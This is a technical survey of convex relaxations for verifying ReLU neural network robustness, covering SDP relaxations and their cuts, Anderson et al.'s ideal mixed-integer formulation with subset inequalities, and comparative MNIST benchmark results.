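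Interior-point methods converge to an optimal matrix of the highest possible rank, so they find a rank-one matrix only if it is the only optimal solution. Zhang therefore calls the relaxation tight only when the rank-one solution is unique. In his experiments, he counts a matrix as rank one if its largest eigenvalue is more than 1,000 times the second largest.

If the matrix has rank greater than one, we can still run the network on the input in its first row. In the two-neuron network, the optimal matrix has rank two and its first row gives x = (ε, 0). This happens to be the worst input, but that is not guaranteed in general.

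### Zhang's restricted attack problem

Zhang starts from the attacker's version of the problem, which asks for the smallest change to an input x̂ that lets a wrong class win. The winning condition describes a half-space of possible outputs of the last hidden layer. Zhang replaces the half-space with a ball of radius ρ around a target output ẑ:

minimize |x − x̂| subject to |f(x) − ẑ| ≤ ρ,

where f(x) is the output of the last hidden layer. If the ball lies inside the half-space, every solution is a real attack, though perhaps not the smallest. As ρ grows and the centre moves away accordingly, the ball fills the half-space and the original problem returns. Since this is a minimization, the SDP gives a lower bound on the distance.

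For a single neuron, the task is to find the x nearest to x̂ with |ReLU(x) − ẑ| ≤ ρ. In the vector picture, **z** lies on or inside the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to **x**. A point outside this sphere is as far from it as from its centre, minus the radius, so the condition on **z** becomes |ẑ**e** − **x**/2| − |**x**|/2 ≤ ρ. Doubling both sides gives

|**x** − 2ẑ**e**| − |**x**| ≤ 2ρ.

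The points whose distances to two fixed points differ by a constant form a hyperbola. The SDP therefore projects the point x̂**e** onto a region bounded by the branch of a hyperbola that bends around the origin. The tip of this branch is (ẑ − ρ)**e**, the true solution when x̂ < ẑ − ρ and 0 < ρ < ẑ. The SDP is exact if the tip is the point of the branch nearest to x̂**e**. Otherwise the nearest point is on the side of the branch, so **x** lies off the line through **e** and the bound is too low. The tip is nearest as long as its distance from x̂**e** is less than the hyperbola's radius of curvature there, which simplifies to Zhang's condition ẑ − x̂ < ẑ²/ρ.

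With x̂ = −1 and ẑ = 1, the SDP is exact for ρ < ½ and for ρ ≥ 1, where x̂ already satisfies the condition and the distance is 0. It is loose between these values. At ρ = 0.8, the nearest valid input is 0.2, at distance 1.2, but the SDP gives a distance of 1.04. The first row of its matrix contains x = −0.28, for which the real neuron outputs 0, which does not satisfy the condition.

### One hidden layer and several

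In a hidden layer with several neurons, each neuron contributes its own hyperbolic region, and the SDP projects onto their intersection. Let W be the weight matrix, ẑ_min the smallest entry of the target, and κ = ‖W‖²·‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞, where ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute row sum. Zhang proves that the SDP is exact if all entries of ẑ are positive and

- ρ < ẑ_min / (2(1 + κ))
- every entry of Wx̂ − ẑ is smaller in absolute value than ẑ_min² / (2ρκ)

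The inverse exists only if the rows of W are linearly independent, so the layer can have at most as many neurons as inputs. In the two-neuron network, κ = 1, and the SDP is exact for every ρ below ¼ when x̂ = (0, 0) and ẑ = (1, 1). These conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

Later papers often cite this result as showing that the relaxation is exact for one hidden layer. The result applies to small balls around an output that the network can produce with all neurons active, whereas the verification problem corresponds to an infinite ρ. The two-neuron network has only one hidden layer, yet its verification bound is loose.

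With more layers, even the restricted problem is usually loose. Zhang's example is ReLU(ReLU(x)), which equals ReLU(x). The second ReLU adds another vector to the SDP, so the first neuron's vector **z** no longer has to lie in a ball around ẑ**e** and only has to satisfy the hyperbola condition. For a given **z**, the nearest **x** is at distance |**z**| − x̂·cos θ, where θ is the angle between **z** and **e**. When x̂ is negative, tilting **z** away from **e** reduces the second term. In the ball, tilting also lengthens **z** quickly, which can outweigh the reduction, but along the hyperbola **z** lengthens more slowly. For x̂ = −1, ẑ = 1 and ρ = 0.4, the SDP for ReLU(x) gives the exact distance of 1.6, while the SDP for ReLU(ReLU(x)) gives 1.43. With these values of x̂ and ẑ, the second SDP is loose for every ρ between 0 and 1.

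Zhang's experiments on MNIST agree with this. He solved 1,000 instances for each setting, using the hidden-layer output of another image as the target. On a small convolutional network, up to 100% of the solutions had rank one when f was the first layer alone, and none did when f included two or more layers. Each instance took 15 to 60 minutes with a custom algorithm. The algorithm can miss a rank-one solution, although Zhang reports that it consistently succeeded when the relaxation was tight.

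A loose relaxation can still produce attacks. In an example with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, the SDP was loose for ρ between 0.4 and 60, but throughout that range the network misclassified the input given by the first row of the SDP's solution matrix.

### The quadratic-constraint program

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas developed another SDP for verification, based on quadratic constraints. Zhang describes it as a different relaxation that comes from robust control, the theory of keeping a system stable under uncertainty. It relies on the S-procedure, which proves an inequality by adding up known quadratic ones with suitable multipliers. For a neuron with input between −1 and 1, take the identity

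(x + 1)/2 − z = ((x + 1)/2 − z)² + ¼(1 − x²) − z(z − x).

On the right, the square is never negative, 1 − x² is non-negative in the box, and z(z − x) is 0 for a ReLU, so the left side is non-negative. This proves the triangle's upper line, z ≤ (x + 1)/2. An SDP can search for such multipliers because a quadratic expression is non-negative everywhere exactly when its matrix is positive semidefinite.

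The program of Raghunathan and colleagues, which searches for the worst matrix P, is dual to the S-procedure, which searches for a proof that no worse P exists. With the same quadratic constraints, the two normally give the same bound. One such program is tighter than another because of the constraints it includes.

### The missing half of the rank condition

Let x be the first row of P without its leading 1, and let X be the block of products. If P has rank one, X − xxᵀ is zero. Positive semidefiniteness requires only that X − xxᵀ have no negative eigenvalue. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2020) attributes the gap to the missing opposite condition, that X − xxᵀ have no positive eigenvalue. If the entries of P are read as averages, X − xxᵀ is a covariance matrix, and the relaxation is exact when every variance is zero. The original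 program limits the variance of each input and neuron through its quadratic box constraints. Later authors have added further limits as cuts, which are valid inequalities that remove points no real input produces.

### The triangle inequality as a cut

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2021) adds the upper line of the triangle relaxation to the SDP as one linear inequality per neuron. The inequality is valid because every real neuron satisfies it, and it removes the region where the SDP is looser than the triangle. The new program is provably at least as tight as both the original SDP and the triangle relaxation. It also sets the output of every inactive neuron to exactly 0, so deleting that neuron's row and column doesn't change the bound.

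The weakness that this cut fixes also occurs in trained networks. On a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the original SDP certified fewer images than the linear program at ε = 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04, and took longer.

### Products of linear inequalities

The product of two non-negative quantities is non-negative, so the reformulation-linearization technique (RLT) multiplies pairs of known linear inequalities and replaces each product of variables with the corresponding entry of P. For an input x ≥ l and a neuron output z ≥ 0, this gives z(x − l) ≥ 0, which becomes P[xz] ≥ l·P[z]. Such inequalities limit how strongly two variables can vary together.

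Some products of constraints do not tighten the SDP. Ma and Sojoudi proved that the square of z − v is already non-negative in the SDP, and concluded that RLT only increases the computation time. But they considered only the inequalities z ≥ 0 and z ≥ v. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (*Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, 2022) agreed that this product is redundant, but found useful ones by multiplying the constraints that set the neurons' upper and lower limits. Multiplying the triangle's upper line for one neuron by the output of another also tightens the SDP.

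Two consecutive hidden layers with n and m neurons produce 3nm + 2m² − 2m cuts, or 49,800 for two layers of 100. To limit this number, Lan and colleagues use only products that link one layer to the next, starting with those with the largest weights. They solve the program with 10% of these cross-layer cuts and, if that does not certify the image, again with 20%. For two layers of 100 neurons, 20% is 6,000 inequalities. In tests on random networks with 4 to 10 hidden layers of 15 neurons, the first 20% of the cuts brought most of the improvement, and the deeper networks gained more.

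Neither the triangle cut nor these products improve the bound in the two-neuron network. The SDP's solution is an average of two cases, x₂ = ε and x₂ = −ε. In both, every output stays within its limits and below the triangle's upper line, so the products hold in each case and therefore on average.

### Non-convex cuts

Ma and Sojoudi work on the missing half of the rank condition, which requires the mean of t² to be at most the square of the mean of t for any weighted sum t of the variables. This condition is not convex, so they approximate it by dividing the range of t into equal intervals and replacing the parabola t² on each interval with the straight line between its end points. A real input always satisfies the line's inequality on the interval that contains its t. They then use a linear program to look for a single inequality that is valid for every interval and that the current solution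 violates. If one exists, they add it and solve the SDP again.

They choose the sums t that most violate the missing condition. Each round adds at most one inequality per chosen sum, but each sum requires two more SDPs to find its range and one large linear program to find the cut. The method is exact only in the limit of infinitely many intervals and rounds.

Ma and Sojoudi tested it on networks that classify iris flowers from the small Iris dataset. With 5 hidden layers, the original SDP already certified every input. With 10 hidden layers, the cuts raised the certified share from 0% to 80%. With 15 hidden layers, they raised it from 0% to 60% using 5 points to divide the range, and to 100% using 20 points. On the network with 10 hidden layers, each input took 143 to 166 seconds, more than half of it spent on the linear programs. The detailed results cover five inputs per network, so these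 percentages probably rest on very few cases. Lan and colleagues doubt that the method scales, because every round requires solving an SDP for the whole network.

### Eigenvector constraints and branching

One does not need to control the variance of every weighted sum. In 2023, Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, showed that one sum per neuron is enough. The quadratic part of a neuron's product condition z(z − v) = 0 is a difference of two squares, αs² − βt², where α and β are positive and s and t are weighted sums of z and the neuron's inputs. The weights in t come from the eigenvector with the negative eigenvalue, of which there is at most one. Since the SDP enforces the product condition on average, the means of z and v satisfy

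mean(z) · (mean(z) − mean(v)) = β·variance(t) − α·variance(s).

If t does not vary, the right side is at most 0. The left side is at least 0 because the SDP requires z ≥ 0 and z ≥ v. So both sides are 0, and the means satisfy the ReLU exactly.

Lan and colleagues compute limits l and u for t and require the mean of t² to be at most (l + u)·mean(t) − lu, because requiring zero variance would make the program non-convex. This adds at most one constraint per neuron and limits the variance to (u − l)²/4. If the bound is still inconclusive, they split the range of the most violated t at its midpoint and solve an SDP for each half, where the limit on the variance is a quarter as large. With enough splits, the bound converges to the true value. In the two-neuron network, the constraint alone changes nothing, but splitting the range of the first neuron's t excludes the old optimal matrix from both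 halves.

*Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2023) also adds a nonlinear constraint and handles it by solving a sequence of convex programs.

### Certified shares and times

The triangle, product and eigenvector methods were tested on several of the same MNIST benchmarks, each using the first 100 test images. The table gives the share of images certified and the solver time per image. PGD-NN, LP-NN and Grad-NN are the 2018 networks, tested at ε = 0.1. The 6×100 network has five hidden layers of 100 neurons, and the other names follow the same pattern. Batten and colleagues used ε = 0.026 for networks of width 100 and 0.015 for width 200. All three methods split the large matrix into smaller ones for neighbouring layers, which saves time without changing the bound.

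| Network | Withstood PGD | Triangle cut | Product cuts | Eigenvector constraints and branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-NN | 94% | 91%, 160 s | 94%, 3,622 s | 92%, 2,161 s |
| LP-NN | 80% | 80%, 12 s | 80%, 159 s | 80%, 284 s |
| Grad-NN | 84% | 84%, 3,392 s | 84%, 11,141 s | 84%, 6,800 s |
| 6×100 | 91% | 75%, 545 s | 90%, 3,297 s | 80%, 1,379 s |
| 9×100 | 86% | 35%, 470 s | 70%, 10,800 s | 47%, 625 s |
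| 6×200 | 96% | 92%, 2,133 s | – | 93%, 3,875 s |
| 9×200 | 91% | 42%, 1,874 s | – | – |

With product cuts, the SDP certifies every image for which PGD found no adversarial example on the three networks from 2018, so certified accuracy equals accuracy under PGD on those networks. The running times come from different machines, and those for product cuts are estimated from five images with looser neuron limits.

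Tightening the bounds on the neurons also helps. Without product cuts, replacing interval arithmetic with a method that propagates linear expressions raised the certified share from 60% to 75% on the 6×100 network and from 22% to 35% on the 9×100 network. Adding product cuts while keeping the interval arithmetic bounds raised it more, to 82% and 56%.

The 70% for 9×100 is uncertain. The 2022 paper by Lan and colleagues gives the radius as 0.015, where Batten and colleagues used 0.026, but also describes the radii as the same. If 0.015 is not a misprint, the product cuts were tested on an easier problem. The 2023 paper leaves product cuts out of its comparison. It also reports only the combined effect of the eigenvector constraints and branching, so the contribution of each is unknown.

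The two largest networks in these tests each have seven hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. On one, product cuts certified 82% of images at ε = 0.1, taking 5,883 seconds per image. On the other, they certified 26% at ε = 0.3, taking 761 seconds per image. The linear program certified none on either network, but interval bound propagation alone had certified 80% and 22%, so the SDP added little on these networks. On CIFAR-10, for a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the 2023 method certified 18% of images and the triangle cut certified 17%; at most 20% could be certified.

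### The completely positive formulation

Brown and colleagues start from an exact convex program. It requires P to be completely positive, meaning it is a sum of outer products of vectors without negative entries. They prove that the program is minimal, so removing any constraint would make it misrepresent the network.

The two-neuron network shows how non-negative vectors tighten the relaxation. In the SDP's solution, the errors in z₁(z₁ − v₁) cancel between the two cases. To prevent this, we can add the difference s₁ = z₁ − v₁ to the vector as another entry, with constraints that make this equation hold in every term of the sum, and require P to be completely positive. Then z₁ and s₁ are non-negative in every term, so their product is too. Since the products average to 0, each must be 0. If we treat the other neuron and the box the same way, each term describes a real computation of the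 network, so the relaxation's value is an average of real outputs and cannot exceed the true maximum.

The program is convex but no easier than verification, because all the difficulty lies in the requirement that P be completely positive. A tractable SDP can lose tightness by replacing this requirement with a weaker one or by leaving out constraints that the exact formulation needs.

A completely positive matrix has no negative entries, and enforcing this part of the requirement takes little computation. If the input x₂ is shifted to x₂ + ε to make it non-negative, the entry for s₁ and x₂ + ε is the average of (z₁ − v₁)(x₂ + ε). In the SDP's solution for the two-neuron network, this average is −0.29ε², so requiring non-negative entries excludes that solution. The constraint that this entry be non-negative is the product of the linear inequalities z₁ ≥ v₁ and x₂ ≥ −ε, but the product cuts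 of 2022 do not include it.

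## The relaxation of Anderson et al. from a mixed integer formulation

A mixed integer program (MIP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers use branch and bound. They solve a relaxation, which drops the whole-number requirement, and then split the problem on a variable that comes out fractional. Two ways of writing the same MIP can give relaxations that differ greatly in tightness. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018), Anderson, Huchette and colleagues looked for the best way to write a single ReLU neuron. Their formulation adds only one variable per neuron to the triangle relaxation, but it has exponentially many inequalities.

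### The big-M formulation

Take a neuron with n inputs, pre-activation value v = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b and output z = ReLU(v). Each input xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, and v ranges from L < 0 to U > 0 over this box. The standard MIP adds a variable δ that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive:

- z ≥ 0 and z ≥ v
- z ≤ v − L(1 − δ)
- z ≤ Uδ
- δ is 0 or 1

If δ = 1, the second line becomes z ≤ v, so z = v, and the third line has no effect because v never exceeds U. If δ = 0, the third line gives z = 0, and the second has no effect because v is never below L. So δ selects which upper limit applies. This works only if the constants L and U are large enough in absolute value. Textbooks write such a constant as M, which is why this is called the big-M formulation.

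In their October 2026 tutorial, *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, Fang and Serra warn that constants that are too small make the formulation invalid and constants that are too large cause numerical problems. Many solvers also accept a rule such as "if δ = 0, then z ≤ 0" and choose the constants themselves. The tutorial teaches both versions. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes big-M as still the most widely used formulation in the literature, although stronger ones exist, and *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) attributes its popularity to its simplicity.

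The linear relaxation allows any δ between 0 and 1. The third line then requires δ ≥ z/U. The second line is least restrictive when δ is small, so we can insert δ = z/U, which gives

z ≤ U(v − L)/(U − L).

This is the upper line of the triangle. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves the converse, that every point of the triangle satisfies the big-M constraints with δ = z/U, so the big-M relaxation is exactly as tight as the triangle relaxation.

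### Different inputs with the same weighted sum

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the looseness with a neuron on the unit square: v = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Here L = −1.5 and U = 0.5, and the two upper limits of the big-M formulation are

z ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1.5δ and z ≤ 0.5δ.

At the input (1, 0), the pre-activation value is −0.5 and the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows z = 0.25 with δ = 0.5.

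The inputs (1, 0) and (½, ½) have the same pre-activation value v. At (½, ½), every convex relaxation must allow z = 0.25, the average of the true outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1). At the corner (1, 0), a convex relaxation can require the exact output, but big-M allows the same values of z as at (½, ½) because its constraints depend on the input only through v.

In a larger example by Anderson and colleagues, v is the sum of n inputs, each between −γ and γ, and n is even. At the corner (γ, −γ, γ, −γ, …) the inputs cancel and the true output is 0, but the big-M relaxation allows an output of γn/2. Even for fixed n, this error grows without bound as γ increases. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the big-M relaxation can be particularly weak near the boundary of the input box.

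### Sharp and ideal formulations

A MIP formulation of a neuron describes the set of all pairs (x, z) in which z is the true output for the input x. Two definitions measure how well its linear relaxation does this:

- The formulation is sharp if the pairs (x, z) that the relaxation allows, for any δ between 0 and 1, form exactly the convex hull of the true pairs.
- It is ideal if δ is 0 or 1 at every corner of the relaxation.

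Every ideal formulation is sharp, because each corner of its relaxation represents an actual computation of the neuron and every other point is an average of corners. A sharp formulation need not be ideal, since its relaxation can allow only pairs (x, z) that are averages of actual computations and still have a corner with a fractional δ.

The big-M formulation is ideal for a neuron with a single input, but with several inputs it is in general not even sharp, as the unit square shows. *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) describes big-M as the convex hull over one aggregated variable, the weighted sum of the inputs.

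### The extended formulation

Any point of the convex hull is a weighted average of an active computation and an inactive one. An ideal formulation can use this fact directly, with δ as the weight of the active part. It splits the input vector into two vectors, p for the active part and q for the inactive part, each already multiplied by its weight:

- x = p + q
- δlᵢ ≤ pᵢ ≤ δuᵢ and (1 − δ)lᵢ ≤ qᵢ ≤ (1 − δ)uᵢ for every input i
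- z = w·p + bδ and z ≥ 0
- w·q + b(1 − δ) ≤ 0

If δ is strictly between 0 and 1, p/δ and q/(1 − δ) are both inputs in the box. The neuron's pre-activation is at least zero at p/δ and at most zero at q/(1 − δ). If δ is 0 or 1, one of p and q is zero and the other equals x.

Take x = (1, 0) in the unit square again. The second coordinates of p and q are non-negative and add up to 0, so p₂ = 0. The first coordinate of p is at most δ. The output is then z = p₁ − 1.5δ ≤ −0.5δ, and since z can't be negative, both δ and z must be 0. The extended formulation therefore gives the exact output of 0, where big-M allowed 0.25.

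The literature also calls this the multiple choice formulation, and it follows from standard techniques for piecewise linear functions. Its disadvantage is that it adds n continuous variables to a neuron with n inputs, even though a program needs to store only one of the two vectors because p = x − q. In a fully connected layer, each neuron therefore needs its own copy of the whole previous layer. Anderson and colleagues also mention a folklore observation that simplex-based solvers perform worse than expected on such formulations, probably because the repeated blocks make many corners coincide.

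### One inequality for each subset of inputs

Anderson and colleagues' main result removes the copies without losing any tightness. Assume that all weights are positive; replacing xᵢ with −xᵢ turns a negative weight into a positive one. The extended formulation limits each pᵢ from above in two ways. It requires pᵢ ≤ uᵢδ, and because pᵢ = xᵢ − qᵢ, it also requires pᵢ ≤ xᵢ − lᵢ(1 − δ). Inserting the smaller limit for each input into z = w·p + bδ gives

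z ≤ bδ + Σᵢ wᵢ · min{uᵢδ, xᵢ − lᵢ(1 − δ)}.

The right side is a sum of n minima. It is at least z exactly when z stays below every sum obtained by picking one of the two terms for each input. Let I be the set of inputs for which we pick the term with xᵢ. For every subset I of the inputs, this gives the linear inequality

z ≤ Σ_{i in I} wᵢ(xᵢ − lᵢ(1 − δ)) + (b + Σ_{i not in I} wᵢuᵢ)δ.

Anderson et al. state in Proposition 12 that these inequalities, together with z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, the input limits and the requirement that δ be 0 or 1, form an ideal formulation. Eliminating the copies also produces exponentially many lower limits on z, which are unnecessary because each follows from z ≥ 0, z ≥ v and the limits on x and δ.

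If I contains every input, the inequality is the big-M constraint z ≤ v − L(1 − δ), and if I is empty, it is z ≤ Uδ. The big-M formulation therefore contains only two of the 2ⁿ inequalities.

Removing any of the 2ⁿ inequalities enlarges the relaxation if the neuron is unstable and all its weights are non-zero. The inequality for a subset I of the inputs holds with equality for inactive computations in which every input in I is at its lower limit, and for active computations in which every input outside I is at its upper limit. It describes the face of the convex hull that connects these two groups of points.

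A neuron that reads a 4 × 4 patch of a black-and-white image has 16 inputs and 65,536 inequalities. A neuron with 100 inputs has about 10³⁰ inequalities, so no solver can store them all.

### Finding the most violated inequality

A solver can work without the full list of inequalities if it can find them as needed. Separation means taking a point (x, z, δ) that the current relaxation allows and either finding an inequality in the family that the point violates or showing that there is none.

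All 2ⁿ inequalities have the same left side, so the most violated one is the one with the smallest right side. Its terms can be minimised one input at a time. Input i belongs in I exactly when xᵢ − lᵢ(1 − δ) is less than uᵢδ, or

xᵢ < lᵢ(1 − δ) + uᵢδ.

The right side is the value a fraction δ of the way from the input's lower limit to its upper limit. The procedure makes one comparison per input and evaluates the resulting inequality once. If the point satisfies that inequality, it satisfies the whole family. This is Proposition 13 of Anderson et al., and the running time is linear in n.

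The result suggests an iterative method. A solver starts with the big-M formulation, solves its linear relaxation, finds the most violated inequality for each neuron, adds these inequalities, and solves again. The family also has a version without δ, for verifiers that don't use a MIP solver.

### The unit square in full

The neuron with v = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 has two inputs and therefore four subset inequalities:

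| Subset I | Inequality | Right side at x = (1, 0), δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| none | z ≤ 0.5δ | 0.25 |
| {1} | z ≤ x₁ − 0.5δ | 0.75 |
| {2} | z ≤ x₂ − 0.5δ | −0.25 |
| {1, 2} | z ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1.5δ | 0.25 |

The point that big-M wrongly allowed has z = 0.25. To separate it, we compare each input with 0(1 − δ) + 1·δ = 0.5. The first input is 1, so we leave it out of I, and the second is 0, so we include it. The point violates the inequality for I = {2} by 0.5 and satisfies the other three.

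Eliminating δ gives an inequality in the original variables. The empty subset requires δ ≥ 2z, and the subset {2} requires δ ≤ 2(x₂ − z). Both can hold only if 2z ≤ 2(x₂ − z), so

z ≤ 0.5x₂.

By symmetry, z ≤ 0.5x₁ also holds. The neuron satisfies both inequalities because its output is 0 whenever either input is 0 and at most 0.5 when both are 1. Their average is z ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/4, the upper line of the triangle, so that line is now redundant.

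The same neuron shows the difference between sharp and ideal. Adding only z ≤ 0.5x₁ and z ≤ 0.5x₂ to the big-M formulation makes it sharp, because the pairs (x, z) that it allows then form exactly the convex hull. But it is not ideal, since it still has a corner at x = (1, 0), z = 0 and δ = 2/3. The output there is correct, but because δ is fractional, the solver may branch on this neuron unnecessarily. The subset inequality z ≤ x₂ − 0.5δ forces δ to 0 at this input.

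### Beyond the plain ReLU

A ReLU is the maximum of two linear functions, v and 0. Anderson and colleagues derive their result from a general method for the maximum of k linear functions on a common input set. The method also covers max pooling, which image networks use to keep the largest value in a small window. For a box of inputs, it assigns one of the k functions to each of the n inputs, which gives kⁿ inequalities, and separation takes time proportional to nk once the weights are sorted. For k > 2, the formulation is sharp and stays sharp when the solver fixes some of the 0/1 variables, but it isn't always ideal. It is ideal for k = 2, which covers the ReLU and the leaky ReLU, a variant that multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0.

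The method also handles inputs that encode categories, such as the four possible bases at each position of a DNA sequence. Each position is represented by four numbers, exactly one of which is 1, and the convex hull for this set of inputs is smaller than for a box.

### The two-neuron network

For the two-neuron network with z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the triangle relaxation gives a bound of 3ε and the SDP gives about 2.41ε. Neither Anderson and colleagues nor Raghunathan and colleagues compare the subset inequalities with the SDP, but the comparison takes only a few lines for this network.

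For the first neuron, the subset {1} gives

z₁ ≤ x₁ + ε(1 − δ) + εδ = x₁ + ε.

The variable δ cancels. The subset {2} gives z₁ ≤ x₂ + ε in the same way. The second neuron has weight −1 on x₂, so the sign of x₂ changes there. The convex hulls of the two neurons therefore satisfy

- z₁ ≤ min(x₁, x₂) + ε
- z₂ ≤ min(x₁, −x₂) + ε

Adding z₁ ≤ x₂ + ε and z₂ ≤ −x₂ + ε gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2ε, which is the true maximum.

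In the SDP's optimal solution, the input is (ε, 0) and both neurons output 1.21ε. The inequality z₁ ≤ x₂ + ε excludes this solution because it limits z₁ to at most ε at that input. The triangle relaxation can't exclude it, because its upper line is the average of z₁ ≤ x₁ + ε and z₁ ≤ x₂ + ε, which is weaker than the tighter of the two wherever x₁ and x₂ differ.

### A network on which the SDP is tighter

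Larger networks can reverse the order, as in Proposition 1 of Raghunathan et al., where the network has d inputs between −1 and 1, m neurons, and random weights of −1 or +1. The subset inequalities do not help at the input x = 0, as the following calculation shows.

If each input to a single neuron equals the neuron's weight on it, the pre-activation value and the output are both d. Reversing the sign of every input gives a pre-activation value of −d and an output of 0. Every convex relaxation of the neuron, including the tightest, must contain the midpoint of these two input-output pairs, which has input 0 and output d/2.

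The two inputs differ from neuron to neuron, but their midpoint is always 0. At x = 0 the relaxation therefore allows all m neurons to output d/2 at once, so its bound is at least md/2, the same lower limit as for the triangle relaxation. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons, the subset inequalities still give a bound of at least 5,000, while the SDP gives at most about 2,000.

Four inputs and four neurons already suffice if we choose the signs well:

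- v₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄
- v₂ = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄
- v₃ = x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄
- v₄ = x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄

At x = (1, 1, 1, −1) the outputs are 2, 2, 2 and 0, so the true maximum is at least 6. In the SDP, the sphere bound limits the sum of the outputs to half the sum of the pre-activation values plus half the sum of the vector lengths |**v**ᵢ|. The pre-activation values sum to 4x₁, which is at most 4. The cross terms cancel in the sum of the squared lengths, leaving 4(|**x**₁|² + … + |**x**₄|²), which is at most 16, so the four lengths sum to at most 8. The SDP's bound is therefore at most 2 + 4 = 6. Since it can't be lower than the true maximum, both equal 6.

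The subset inequalities allow a total output of at most 8, which is reached at x = 0 when every neuron outputs 2. For any two of the inputs x₂, x₃ and x₄, δ cancels again and the inequality limits the output to 2 plus the two weighted inputs. Averaging over the three possible pairs and adding up the four neurons leaves a bound of 8.

| Network | True maximum | Triangle | SDP | Subset inequalities |
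|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 2 neurons, ε = 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.41 | 2 |
| 4 inputs, 4 neurons, ε = 1 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

So each relaxation is tighter than the other on some networks. The subset inequalities describe each neuron perfectly, but once the input is fixed, one neuron's output doesn't constrain another's. The SDP describes a single neuron less accurately but uses one matrix for all of them. A program with both kinds of constraints would be exact on both networks in the table.

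### Ideal for a neuron, not for a network

A formulation for a whole network combines the formulations for its neurons through shared variables. Anderson and colleagues point out that the combination does not necessarily keep properties such as being ideal. In the four-neuron network above, each neuron has an ideal formulation, but the linear relaxation of the whole network has a maximum of 8. If δ had whole-number values at every corner of the relaxation, every corner would be an actual computation of the network and the maximum would be 6. Some corner must therefore have a fractional δ, and an exact solver still has to branch.

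In deeper networks, the relaxation loses tightness for another reason. The ideal formulation assumes that a neuron's inputs can take any combination of values in a box. This is true for the first hidden layer, but the inputs to later layers are outputs of earlier neurons and depend on one another. In the two-neuron network, each output can reach 2ε, but their sum never exceeds 2ε. Suppose a second layer contains the neuron ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 3ε). This neuron is always inactive, but the box allows its pre-activation to reach ε. Maximising z₁ + z₂ over the relaxation of the first layer instead of the box gives 2ε, which shows that the neuron is stable.

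Anderson and colleagues justify their focus on single neurons by the practical experience that, among formulations of similar size, MIP solvers usually solve those with stronger parts faster.

### Experiments on MNIST

To test this, Anderson and colleagues verified a small MNIST classifier. It has a convolutional layer with 676 ReLUs, a second convolutional layer without ReLUs, and a fully connected layer with 16 ReLUs. They trained the network twice, once normally and once with L1 regularization, which penalises the absolute values of the weights. The two versions classified 97.2% and 98.0% of the test images correctly, respectively.

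For each version they created 100 verification problems with ε = 0.1, each consisting of a random test image and a random wrong class. The solver was Gurobi 7.5.2, a commercial MIP solver, running on a single thread with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. They compared four methods:

- big-M with subset inequalities, added by separation, with Gurobi's own cuts switched off
- big-M with Gurobi's default settings, which include its general-purpose cuts
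- big-M without any cuts
- the extended formulation with Gurobi's default settings

The table gives average times and optimality gaps. The gap is the relative difference, when the solver stops, between its upper bound and the value of the best solution it has found. The averages are shifted geometric means, which reduce the influence of extreme values.

| Method | Ordinary training: time | Gap | Fastest on | L1 regularization: time | Gap | Fastest on |
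|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M with subset inequalities | 174 s | 0.53% | 81 | 9 s | 0% | 100 |
| Big-M, default | 1,233 s | 6.03% | 0 | 435 s | 1.80% | 0 |
| Big-M, no cuts | 1,800 s | 125.6% | 0 | 1,646 s | 21.52% | 0 |
| Extended | 890 s | 1.26% | 6 | 1,120 s | 3.00% | 0 |

On the network with ordinary training, the subset inequalities made the solver about seven times faster than default big-M. The real speedup is probably larger, because default big-M reached the time limit on 79 of the 100 problems and those runs count as only 30 minutes each. Without cuts, big-M reached the limit every time. The extended formulation reached it on only 19 problems, so its tighter relaxation made it more reliable than default big-M despite its size.

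L1 regularization changed the order of the slower methods. Default big-M now solved 70 problems and was faster on average than the extended formulation. The subset inequalities solved all 100, each in less than two minutes and 69 of them in less than ten seconds. Anderson and colleagues attribute the difference to sparsity, although only 4% of the weights in the regularized network are zero, compared with 0.3% without regularization. The average share of stable ReLUs changed much more, from 27.8% to 73.1%, which reduced the number of neurons that need a 0/1 variable from about 500 to about 190.

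The extended formulation can perform worse than big-M despite having the tighter relaxation. This fits an observation by Tsay and colleagues that a solver may need fewer branches with a convex hull formulation, but each linear program it solves is harder.

A separate test in the shorter conference version of the paper used a network with about 2,800 ReLUs and ε = 10/256. Here Anderson and colleagues did not try to solve the problems completely and compared only the upper bounds before any branching:

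| Method | Average bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M, no cuts | 302 | 3 s |
| Big-M with subset inequalities | 255 | 8 s |
| Big-M, default, stopped after 15 s | 290 | 15 s |
| Big-M, default | 247 | 613 s |
| Extended | none | 1,800 s |

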